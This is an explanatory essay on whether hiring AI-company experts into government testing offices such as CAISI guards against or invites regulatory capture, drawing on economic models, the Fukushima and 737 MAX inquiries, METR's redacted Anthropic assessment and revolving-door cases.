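# Expertise within government AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture

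## What do expertise in government and regulatory capture mean?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over the officials who regulate it that policy serves the industry at the public's expense. Expertise in government means having staff who understand what they regulate and don't have to rely on what companies tell them. In AI policy the two subjects are hard to separate, because many of the people who understand the most capable models gained that knowledge at the few companies that build them.

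Suppose a company gives a government office its new model a few weeks before release. Officials must judge whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon, and whether the company's safeguards would prevent that. The people best able to judge have built similar models, quite possibly at the same company. They may still own its shares or hope to work there again.

In spring 2026, Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, took over the US Commerce Department's AI testing office and lost the job four days later. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, Burns had moved across the country and given up Anthropic equity for the job, but White House officials worried about the Anthropic connection. The administration was then in an open dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to loosen its limits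 on autonomous weapons. The removal may have been a sensible precaution against industry influence, a waste of a rare expert, or mostly a by-product of that dispute.

Burns briefly led the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, for dangers to national security. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025, as Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* uses the center's current name, adopted in autumn 2026. The center's British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI in the UK. Britain set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025.

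### What counts as capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that both goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. The definition adapts earlier ones by Daniel Carpenter, Liam Wren-Lewis and Ernesto Dal Bó. People use "capture" more loosely, often for any policy that a company likes.

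Many cases that look like capture fail this test. If engineers from an AI company warn a ministry that models can easily cheat on its planned safety test, and the ministry fixes the test, industry has influenced policy but the public is better off, so this isn't capture. If a legislature that no lobbyist has approached writes a definition so clumsy that it exempts the most dangerous models, the companies gain and the public loses, but the cause is a mistake rather than industry influence. The difference matters because the two problems call for opposite remedies. The remedy for a mistake is more in-house expertise, which may well mean hiring from industry, whereas someone who confused the mistake with capture would want fewer industry people in government.

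This test is awkward to apply because it depends on what counts as "the public interest". In 17 interviews, AI policy experts gave Wei and colleagues 14 different goals for regulation, although preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews. Anyone who alleges capture is therefore also making a claim about what good policy would have been, and should state that claim.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use a stricter definition, under which an industry must turn regulation away from the public interest consistently or repeatedly, and must do so by its own "intent and action". They say that anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of that shift. They require this much because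 they think most accusations of capture go further than the evidence supports. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and soon afterwards US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the new federal railway commission. Olney wrote that as such a commission aged, it would be more and more inclined to take "the business and railroad view of things." Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter proves only that one interested observer expected the railways to capture the commission, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that they did.

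The two definitions differ most over a former company researcher who joins a testing office and sincerely continues to think as the company does, though nobody there has bribed or even contacted them. This may lead to what is usually called cultural capture, in which officials come to share an industry's assumptions through group identity, personal networks or deference to status. Wei and colleagues count cultural capture as a channel of influence even where companies only take advantage of existing social ties. Carpenter and Moss accept it only where firms actively set out to shape opinion for their own benefit. Much of the worry about AI hiring concerns sincere people of this kind, so the stricter definition would exclude much of it from "capture". The looser definition includes it but makes the charge easy to level and hard to refute.

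Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would do better with no regulation, or with a completely new regime, and weak when special interests have reduced the benefits of regulation but left it worth having. They suspect weak capture is fairly common. If so, finding some industry influence in an agency is a reason to repair it but does not, on its own, justify closing it.

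### Strict rules or weak ones

The modern theory of regulatory capture starts with the economist George Stigler, who proposed in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation and benefits from it. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in the article. Stigler argued that a firm would want rules rather than money because a subsidy attracts newcomers, who then share it, while a rule that keeps newcomers out protects the gain. His examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start up since the board's creation in 1938.

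Stigler's main example is state limits on the size and weight of trucks. Every American state had such limits by the early 1930s, and the railways had an interest in keeping them low because they were losing short-haul freight to trucks. Stigler predicted that states would allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where the average rail haul was long (so that trucks competed less with trains), and where the roads were good. Those three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

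The Texas and Louisiana rule is better evidence than the statistics because it is hard to think of another purpose for it. Stigler inferred a law's purpose just from who benefited. Carpenter and Moss object that almost any rule benefits somebody, so a search for winners will nearly always succeed.

Applied to AI, Stigler's theory predicts that the biggest companies will welcome strict licensing, because they can afford the lawyers and testing teams and start-ups cannot. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) opposes new technology laws in general on similar grounds, arguing that they entrench incumbents and that large technology firms are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. One cause Dickinson cites is that agencies short of expertise have to turn to the regulated industry's experts for guidance. Dickinson proposes relying on general law, such as liability for harm,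 and writing few new statutes.

More recent scholars worry about the opposite, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. It occurs when organised firms make regulation weaker than would serve the public interest, whether in the text of a rule or in its enforcement. They also think this kind is easier to organise, because lower costs suit every firm in an industry, while a barrier to entry helps some firms and hurts others. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that this kind of capture would leave AI with weak rules or none.

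For the most serious risks, capture that weakens rules is much worse than capture that protects large companies from competition. A licensing regime that shelters three large companies may raise prices and stifle competitors but still lower the chance of a disaster, a benefit that rules too weak to stop a dangerous model don't provide.

An office like CAISI can be captured even though it does not license anything, because it can still soften its tests or let companies trade on its reputation. Companies submit models by agreement. The testing framework that the White House finalised in August 2026 is also voluntary, and was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. Reich (2025), in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk by a Stanford political philosopher who had worked at the US institute, describes a standing worry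 there that people would mistake its narrow tests for a certificate of safety. Reich thought companies had every reason to want the testing, because it let them say credibly that they were not the only ones evaluating their models.

Groups other than industry can also capture regulation. Carpenter and Moss use "regulated industry" as shorthand and allow that labour unions or activists, who may value safety more than the general public does, can shape regulation to serve their own ends. Stigler too wrote of an industry "or other group of like-minded people". This wider sense is special-interest capture, and in AI policy it could cover a foundation or a social movement that places its people in government.

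### Three kinds of expertise

Calls for "more expertise in government" can mean at least three things. One is technical skill, the ability to design and run a test of a model and tell a real result from a fluke. Another is inside knowledge of a company, such as who can delay a release, which checks staff skip when a deadline slips, and what a carefully worded safety report leaves out. A third is knowledge of regulation, which means knowing what powers an agency has, how to write a rule that courts will uphold, and how to get it enforced.

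Few people have all three. Reich, who had no technical training, joined the US institute on the same day as Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher who took charge of developing its tests. Reich uses digital watermarking, the hidden marking of AI-made content, to show why such people need each other. A legislature can easily pass a law requiring watermarks, but the law has no effect until someone with technical knowledge has worked out a standard.

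These kinds of knowledge come from different places, so they carry different risks of capture. Lawyers and career civil servants know regulation. Universities can supply much of the technical skill, but less of it at the frontier, where companies own the models and computing power. Only people who have worked at a company know it from the inside, and that knowledge bears most directly on information asymmetry, economists' term for the company knowing more about its systems than the official who must judge them. CAISI said in its May 2026 announcement of new testing agreements that developers often give it models with safeguards reduced or removed so that it can measure the underlying capabilities. Those tests show what a model can do without its safeguards, but someone who used to work on the safeguards can more easily guess how well the finished versions will hold up and how hard the company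 has really tried to break them.

### How experts enter government, and who pays them

The revolving door is the movement of people between government and the industry it regulates. Moving from industry to government is called entry, and the reverse is called exit. Government can bring in experts in several ways, which differ in who pays the expert's salary and what ties the expert keeps.

| Route | Who pays | Tie to an outside employer |
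|---|---|---|
| Permanent post | The government | None by contract, though old shares and friendships may remain |
| Political appointment | The government | The same; the job often ends with the administration |
| Special government employee (US) | The government, or nobody | The expert may keep a private job |
| Fellowship | Often the sponsor, such as a foundation; sometimes the host agency | To the sponsor |
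| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (US) | The agency, the lender or both | The expert has a job to return to |
| Secondment from a company | Usually the company; the government may reimburse it | The expert remains the company's employee |

In the United States, part-time advisers can work for the government as special government employees. The U.S. Code's *§ 202. Definitions* allows them to serve up to 130 days in any 365-day period, with or without pay. According to the official guidance *Special Government Employees*, Congress created the category because the government could not get the expertise it needed if temporary advisers had to give up their private careers. Congress relaxed some of the conflict-of-interest rules for them, so this is the easiest way for an expert to serve the government and a company in the same month.

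The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets a federal agency borrow staff from state governments, universities, federally funded research centres and certain other organisations. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the federal personnel office's guide, sets the term at up to two years, with a possible two-year extension. The agency may pay all, some or none of the cost. Borrowed staff can lead projects but cannot do other supervisory work such as rating employees' performance. They are subject to federal conflict-of-interest laws, including the ban on taking part in matters in which they or their employer have a financial interest. Organisations outside the named categories must show evidence of non-profit status, so an ordinary AI company cannot lend its engineers this way, though a foundation can.

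Reich worked full time at the US institute on such a loan from April 2024 to January 2025, and Stanford paid. Reich joked that costing the government nothing was one of the chief qualifications for the job. Cost mattered because Congress had never authorised or funded the institute, which relied on what Reich called "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget. An agency with so little money takes the experts whom others are willing to pay for, which gives those funders some of the choice over who works there.

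### Catastrophic and existential risk

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths from a weapon built with AI's help. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including through loss of control over AI systems. An engineered pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity could recover.

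Government testing mostly concerns catastrophic risk. CAISI works mainly on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. The voluntary commitments that led to the institute's creation also covered autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. This is closer to loss of control. An official can judge tests for weapons risks very well and still have no opinion about whether humanity might lose control of AI, or dismiss the idea.

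People take three positions on whom regulators should hire. The first is that expertise protects against capture. An agency that can run its own tests does not have to rely on a company's account of test results, and it can tell useful advice from self-serving arguments. If that is right, better-staffed regulators should find more problems and give in to companies less often.

The opposing view is that experts hired from companies bring capture with them. They arrive with the industry's assumptions, friends in its companies, and sometimes shares in them. The more an agency relies on these experts, the fewer other staff it has who could notice a bias toward industry. If this view is right, rules would soften as an agency hired more people from industry, however skilled they were.

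The remaining position is that an official's concerns matter more than their skill or background. Someone who understands models perfectly but doesn't take extinction risk seriously will build very good tests for other problems. On this view, expertise helps with existential risk only when combined with concern about catastrophic risk, and a government that hired on that principle would have to turn away some of the most skilled people it could get.

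## Does a better-informed regulator resist capture or attract it?

An official who cannot follow a company's technical argument can say so, reject the argument, or accept it anyway. In *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*, Hakenes and Schnabel (2013) built an economic model in which some officials accept such arguments, and bad banks escape regulation as a result. They wanted to explain why regulators did so little to prevent the 2008 financial crisis. Those regulators had once set fixed minimums for bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. From 1996 they let banks use their own risk models to calculate more and more of the requirement, and capital fell as low as $2 for every $100 of assets.

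Hakenes and Schnabel borrowed their title from the economist Martin Hellwig, who thought regulators were so impressed by the banks' methods that they forgot how far a bank's interests differ from the public's. Hakenes and Schnabel suggest instead that some regulators didn't understand the methods and didn't want to say so.

### The official who bluffs

In the model, a bank is either good or bad, and only the bank knows which. Hakenes and Schnabel work through an example in which half of all banks are good. A good bank gets into trouble 20% of the time and a bad bank 80%. Tight regulation costs society 4.4 whatever happens, while a crisis at a loosely regulated bank costs 10. Regulating an unknown bank loosely therefore has an expected cost of 5 (a 50% chance of losing 10), so the official regulates tightly by default. The official will regulate loosely only if at least 60% sure that the bank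 is good.

To change the official's mind, the bank presents an argument, such as a study or a stress test. It pays for each argument it examines and discards those that favour regulation until it finds one that doesn't. Only 20% of a bad bank's arguments are favourable to the bank, compared with 80% of a good bank's, so a bad bank expects a longer search and is less likely to start one. A favourable argument therefore gives the official some evidence that the bank is good, even though the bank selected it.

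Arguments also vary in complexity from 0 to 1, and the bank in the example can produce arguments up to 0.7. A fully skilled official understands all of them and can make the bank's task harder by refusing any that are too simple. Narrowing the acceptable range lengthens the search, so more bad banks drop out. In this example, the official sets the minimum complexity at 0.432, just high enough that 60% of the banks that get through are good.

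In this model, an official's ignorance does no damage on its own. A less skilled official might understand arguments only up to a complexity of 0.5. If the official tells the bank this, the bank knows that anything more complex is useless, and the official can set the minimum at 0.232. The acceptable range is as wide as before, the same banks get through, and the decisions are just as good.

The damage starts when the official has a career to protect. Later employers will pay for skill, and asking for simpler arguments would reveal a lack of it, so the less skilled official copies the skilled one's standard. The bank can't tell which kind of official it is facing, but it knows that some can't understand arguments with a complexity above 0.5. It can therefore present a sufficiently complicated argument for regulation as an argument against it. A skilled official notices this and regulates,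 but one who is only pretending to understand approves. A later crisis makes people suspect that the official was pretending, but doesn't prove it, because good banks sometimes fail too.

The bluffer understands less of a bank's case as the bank becomes more sophisticated. The share of good banks among those the bluffer approves falls from 60% towards 50%, the share in the whole population. At that point, the bluffer's approvals cause a social loss of about 5 per bank, compared with 4.4 from regulating every bank without listening to anyone.

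Hakenes and Schnabel's argument is theoretical, and they don't test it on data. The official in their model sees a single argument and can't ask a colleague for a second opinion, though most real officials can. The model also leaves out two other kinds of capture that they mention, which come from former bankers joining the regulator and from regulators hoping for well-paid jobs at banks. That omission matters a great deal here because one of their remedies is to pay regulators enough to compete with banks for the best experts. In the model this can only help, because nobody can be both skilled and loyal to the banks.

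Still, the mechanism fits AI testing uncomfortably well. A company may argue that a dangerous ability in its model doesn't matter because a monitoring system would catch any misuse, and checking that argument takes knowledge of how such systems fail. A lawyer in the testing office can ask basic questions without embarrassment, but the person hired as the office's expert has the most to lose by asking, even though their knowledge may be a year out of date in a field that changes within months.

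Admitting ignorance helps only if the official then insists on an argument they can check. In Hakenes and Schnabel's model, the honest official asks the bank for a simpler case and then judges it. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator John Kennedy invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to "tell us what rules to implement", according to Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories*. Kennedy did not pretend to know the answer, but he was offering to let a company executive do the judging. Oxford Political Review connects this sort of deference to the reforms of the 1980s and 1990s, when many governments contracted out their technology and gradually lost the staff who understood it.

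### Fukushima and the 737 MAX

Bluffing is hard to study directly because it leaves few traces in official records. But inquiries into two disasters describe regulators that had come to depend on the companies they oversaw.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Japan's parliament set up an independent commission, which called the accident man-made in its 2012 report. The commission concluded that the nuclear regulator lacked the expertise to assure safety and that this lack had resulted in regulatory capture. Officials had put off new rules and left operators to apply safety measures voluntarily. In the early 1990s another government body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had asked the utilities to draft the reasons why its guidelines need not cover a long loss of power, the kind of failure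 that later destroyed the reactors.

Yet the commission also found that the regulator and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity, and that the regulator did not make TEPCO do anything about it. The commission gave several reasons besides missing expertise. TEPCO fought new rules because they might interrupt operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. The regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and its officials were so committed to the idea that the plants were safe that they were reluctant to write rules implying otherwise. Better engineers might have drafted their own guidelines, but they would still have worked for a ministry that promoted nuclear power.

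The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chose to rely on Boeing's knowledge when it certified the 737 MAX. It delegated much of the work to Boeing employees, who checked the aircraft on the agency's behalf while Boeing paid them. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief on AI regulators, says Boeing had lobbied for such self-certification for decades. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, acting on data from a faulty sensor.

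Much of the final report published by the House transportation committee's majority in September 2020 concerns what the FAA did not know. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. Boeing assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds, and it did not tell the FAA about the result. Boeing staff also agreed to avoid presenting MCAS as a new function because that might bring closer scrutiny, and a Boeing employee who represented the FAA went along with this.

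But the committee also found cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own specialists, who had understood a danger and objected. Some specialists, for example, wanted better protection for the 737 MAX's rudder cables against debris from a failed engine, but managers sided with Boeing. The committee also blamed commercial pressure, because Boeing was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus. In Japan, too, the regulator failed to act on a hazard it knew about. The two inquiries count against the idea that hiring experts is enough. They don't show how much of the harm came from ignorance, because neither could determine what a more skilled regulator would have done under the same pressures.

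### Experts who cannot see the evidence

Von Knebel describes two ways a company can exploit knowing more than its regulator. It can flood officials with complicated material, as the banks do in Hakenes and Schnabel's model, or it can show them only some of what it knows. Expertise helps less against selective disclosure, because even a skilled engineer can't assess a document the company hasn't shared.

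A late-2026 study by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. This bears on the most serious risks because faster improvement leaves less time to find out what is wrong with the models. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview employees. METR estimated that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

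METR could publish its main conclusions but not the reasons for them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Readers therefore know they are missing something important, and roughly what it concerns, but they can't check METR's reasoning.

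METR's access revealed a discrepancy that no outsider could have found. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which the company put its central estimate just under two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that the true figure might be 1.97. The public sentence was consistent with all of this but would have left readers with the wrong impression. METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

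Anthropic also defends the redactions on safety grounds. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, argued in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He may well be right, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would say the same thing, and nobody without access to the redacted passages can tell how much of the material fits his description. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes this as a recurring dispute, because information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks.

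A British parliamentary committee soon ran into this problem when its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic in late November for the full report. Pip White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He pointed out that a reason not to publish something doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it private. McCandlish's roadmap argument loses most of its force if the committee keeps the report confidential.

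None of this is regulatory capture by Wei and colleagues' definition, since no policy has yet gone against the public interest because of it. METR also isn't a regulator, and it takes no payment from the companies, although they do give it access and free use of their models. The case is evidence only about gaps in knowledge. Anthropic chose to let skilled outsiders in, which narrowed the gap between company and evaluator, but the gap between company and government stayed almost as wide because the government had neither the documents nor, apparently, any quick way to compel their release.

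### Why knowledge is worth capturing

If a government got both the experts and the documents, its testing office would know things that could cost a company a great deal of money. The company would then have a new reason to influence the office. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) sets out the standard model of this problem.

The model has three parties: a regulated firm, an agency that investigates it, and Congress, which decides what to pay the firm for its services. The firm's costs are naturally either low or high, and at first only the firm knows which. Congress wants the service either way, so it has to offer terms that a high-cost firm could accept. A low-cost firm can then pose as high-cost and keep the difference. Economists call this extra profit (*R*) an information rent, because the firm earns it only if others don't know its costs.

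The agency sometimes finds proof of the firm's true costs. It can hide this proof but cannot forge it. If the agency proves to Congress that costs are low, Congress pays less and the firm loses its rent, so a low-cost firm would give up to *R* for the agency's silence. The firm has no reason to buy the silence of an agency that has found nothing, as an incompetent agency will not have.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the rent is $50 million and half of all firms have low costs. If the agency finds proof one time in ten, a firm that doesn't yet know its own costs would expect to gain $2.5 million from having the agency on its side (0.1 × 0.5 × 50). If better staff raise the agency's success rate to eight in ten, the expected gain rises to $20 million, giving the firm eight times as much reason to cultivate the agency's officials.

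To keep the agency honest, Congress must make reporting pay at least as well as silence. Laffont and Tirole call such an arrangement collusion-proof. In simplified notation, it requires

*s*₁ − *s*₀ ≥ *kR*

Here *s*₁ is what the agency's officials receive when they hand over proof, and *s*₀ is what they receive when they report finding nothing. The rent at stake is *R*, and *k* is the value to an official of each dollar the firm spends on them, which is normally below 1 because the firm can't hand over cash and has to use clumsier favours, such as a job in a few years' time. The reward for handing over proof must exceed the reward for silence by at least as much as the firm's best offer is worth to the official. With a rent of $50 million and *k* at 0.4, the difference would have to be at least $20 million, which no civil service will pay.

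Congress can also shrink *R*. Laffont and Tirole find that the threat of capture leads Congress to reduce what interest groups stand to gain or lose from regulation. For firms, this means low-powered incentives, which are contracts that reimburse most of a firm's costs. A firm with such a contract gains little by hiding how efficient it is, but it also has less reason to become efficient.

The condition does not include the probability that the agency finds proof. Once an official has proof, the size of the temptation depends on the money at stake and on how easily the firm can pass on favours, not on the official's skill. But skilled officials face the temptation more often. Their skill also makes a long-term relationship with the agency more valuable to the firm, and dinners and job offers are investments in that relationship.

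Laffont and Tirole also reject the idea that regulation goes to whichever group would pay most for it. In their model, a group has more power when it benefits from Congress staying ignorant, because the agency can help it simply by keeping quiet. A group that wants the truth to come out has less power because Congress already rewards the agency for revealing it. A company that wants to hide a dangerous test result is therefore in the stronger position.

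In the model, an agency that might be captured is never worse for Congress than no agency, because Congress knows the agency may be hiding something and can always ignore it and offer the terms it would have offered without one. The model is therefore not an argument for ignorant regulators. Real governments are less careful than this Congress. When a testing office announces that it found no serious problem, ministers and journalists tend to take this as good news about the AI system, and few of them trust it less because somebody at the office might want a job with the developer.

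The evidence is also more ambiguous in AI. A firm's accounts may settle what its costs are, but METR wrote that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had "multiple plausible interpretations". An official who favours the company can report an ambiguous test result openly and choose the milder interpretation. Nobody could prove that the official did anything wrong, and the official may not even be aware of the bias.

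Companies may also supply more information to an office they think they can influence. In Tai's model in *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, an industry can spend money on pure persuasion or on persuasion that also produces useful information, and the chance of winning the official over gives it a reason to produce more of that information. This could plausibly apply to CAISI, which depends on companies to submit their models voluntarily. If companies regarded the office as hostile whatever they did, some might stop sending models.

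### A worked example

Ignorance and knowledge can each lead to capture, then, and which danger is greater depends on the numbers. Nobody has measured them for AI, but an illustrative example shows how the trade-off works. Imagine that a model has a real hazard. A testing office finds it with probability *p*, and industry has captured the office with probability *c*. An honest office that finds the hazard reports it, which is worth 100. A captured office that finds it tells the public that all is well, which costs 100. If the office finds nothing, it changes nothing. The value of the office is then

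*p*[(1 − *c*)100 − *c*100]

An office with few experts might have *p* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.1, which gives 0.2 × (90 − 10) = 16. An office full of people from AI companies might find the hazard 80% of the time but face a much higher risk of capture. The table gives the second office's value at different levels of capture risk, with and without the loss from false reassurance.

| Office | Chance of capture | Value if false reassurance costs 100 | Value if a captured office only stays silent |
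|---|---|---|---|
| Few experts (*p* = 0.2) | 0.10 | 16 | 18 |
| Many experts (*p* = 0.8) | 0.10 | 64 | 72 |
| Many experts | 0.40 | 16 | 48 |
| Many experts | 0.50 | 0 | 40 |
| Many experts | 0.775 | −44 | 18 |

The expert office is the better choice unless its chance of capture exceeds 0.40, four times that of the office with few experts. This threshold rises to 0.775 if the loss from false reassurance is left out. With the loss included, an office that is more likely than not to be captured does harm on average, and the more skilled it is, the more harm it does.

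The lower break-even assumes that an office which misses the hazard misleads nobody, which favours the office with few experts. But an office that doesn't understand a model may approve it anyway, like Hakenes and Schnabel's bluffing official, and the public will be just as reassured as if a captured expert had lied. If every failure to report the hazard scores −100, whatever the reason, the value becomes 200*p*(1 − *c*) − 100. That is −64 for the office with few experts, and the expert office again does better until its chance of capture reaches 0.775. So the case against experts is strongest where an unskilled office would admit what it doesn't know and the public would listen.

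The example treats *p* and *c* as independent, although in Laffont and Tirole's model companies have more reason to attempt capture as an office gets better at finding things. It ignores false alarms, which might be more common in an office with few experts and would damage its credibility. It assumes that somebody acts on a report, which isn't guaranteed when testing is voluntary. It also treats capture as all or nothing, whereas a real office might be strict about small hazards and lenient about one that would delay a major release. This last simplification is the most serious for existential risk, because an office with an excellent average record could still fail in the case that mattered most.

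It also takes *c* as given. Safeguards can lower *c*, and studies of the revolving door in other industries give some idea of how high it might be. In AI, it will depend largely on what the experts bring with them from the companies they left.

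## How could experts from AI companies capture policy?

The argument that experts from AI companies will capture policy has five steps:

1. Most people who understand frontier models well work, or used to work, for the few companies that build them.
2. When a government hires these people, they keep some tie to the industry, such as shares, friends, hopes of a future job, or a way of thinking.
3. The tie tilts their judgement in the companies' favour.
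4. Officials who know less about AI defer to them.
5. Policy therefore serves the companies at the public's expense.

Capture can happen without anyone being corrupt, and the experts may not notice it. But the argument fails if any step is false, and there is less evidence for the later steps.

In January and February 2024, when the American and British testing institutes were a few months old, Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts how companies were influencing US policy. They found the experts through employers, published lists of specialists, web searches and personal referrals, and deliberately invited people with different backgrounds and ideologies. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Of the 17 interviews, one was with a current congressional staffer and one with a former staffer. The rest were with people at universities, research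 organisations, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four of these were in Britain or the EU. Wei and colleagues showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy at the time.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (steering which problems and solutions officials discuss) | 15 |
| Advocacy (lobbying, private meetings, events) | 13 |
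| Academic capture (influence on researchers who then influence officials) | 10 |
| Information management (withholding facts or releasing them selectively) | 9 |
| Status (deference to people who seem more expert or successful) | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |
| Revolving door | 6 at most |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

These figures count the interviews that raised each channel, so a channel mentioned in every interview may still have little effect. The sample was also small and not random. Even so, the revolving door ranks surprisingly low given how often it features in accusations of capture. Two interviewees said it was not yet a major issue, while others expected it to become one once there were rules worth influencing. Most interviewees did not think US AI policy was captured at that point, though many were uneasy about how much influence industry had.

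The interviewees also described a revolving door that ran mostly from government to industry. AI companies had hired lobbying firms that employed former congressional staff. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had gone to Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums. The interviews therefore offer little evidence about company researchers who join a regulator, the case the five-step argument is about.

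### Who has the skill?

One interviewee, an executive at an advocacy group, compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s and said that few credible leaders on AI policy had no ties to industry and would not look for a job there after leaving government. Dickinson cites an April 2025 report in which the Government Accountability Office, the federal audit office, described "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise" and said that agencies paid too little to recruit and keep specialists.

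Metcalf (2025) argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, by which Metcalf means that powerful organisations use regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. According to Dickinson, Metcalf's reasons are that the technology changes quickly, companies know far more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Safety rules are also hard to judge by their results. If a rule is meant to prevent a disaster that has never happened, a company can defend it as a sensible precaution for years, even if its main effect is to keep out competitors.

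The speed of change matters most for hiring, because an expert's knowledge goes out of date so quickly that a government has to keep hiring from the companies or asking them questions. It never builds up a staff whose ties to the companies have had time to fade. But all of Metcalf's reasons also apply to a regulator with no experts, which would have to take the companies' word for nearly everything. They are better reasons to be wary of AI safety rules in general than to keep company people out of government.

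People outside the companies also have technical skill, as METR's work at Anthropic showed. Knowledge of how the companies operate is harder to find outside them. Dickinson argues that even technically skilled officials will not know how firms adjust their systems after deployment or weigh one goal against another, because that knowledge doesn't pass easily from a firm to the state. So a government could find many of its testers outside the companies but would still need some former employees.

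### What do they bring with them?

Shares are the easiest tie to industry to check, and the case of David Sacks shows how many an official can keep. Sacks, a venture capitalist, served as the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency while keeping a role at Craft Ventures, the investment firm Sacks co-founded. Weiss (2025) reported in *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* that Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, of which at least $85 million belonged to Sacks personally. Sacks also sold stakes in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI. But according to Michigan Public (2025), public documents showed that Sacks and Craft still had more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI.

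Sacks got two waivers from the federal ban on officials handling matters that affect their own finances. The first, from March 2025, covered digital assets. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver for His AI Crypto Czar* quotes the memo, which waived conflicts over "particular matters of general applicability" in that industry. Such matters affect a whole industry rather than one named company, so they include much of what a policy adviser works on. The second, from June, covered AI holdings, according to *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*.

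Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told Michigan Public that these were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked the rigorous, objective analysis such documents need. Sacks's supporters reply that the job came at a real cost to him. All Global News' *David Sacks* reports that he had also begun selling interests in about 90 venture capital funds. A person close to Sacks said that Craft now needed White House ethics approval for every deal involving AI or crypto. That requirement restricts new investments, but it doesn't address the hundreds that Sacks and Craft already held, whose value depended partly on policies Sacks was helping to make.

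Sacks's government post could also help those companies without him doing anything. When the AI start-up Vultron announced that it had raised $22 million, it pointed out that the White House's AI adviser had co-founded one of its investors. Senator Warren's office (2025) wrote to Sacks to ask whether he had worked more days than a temporary adviser is allowed to.

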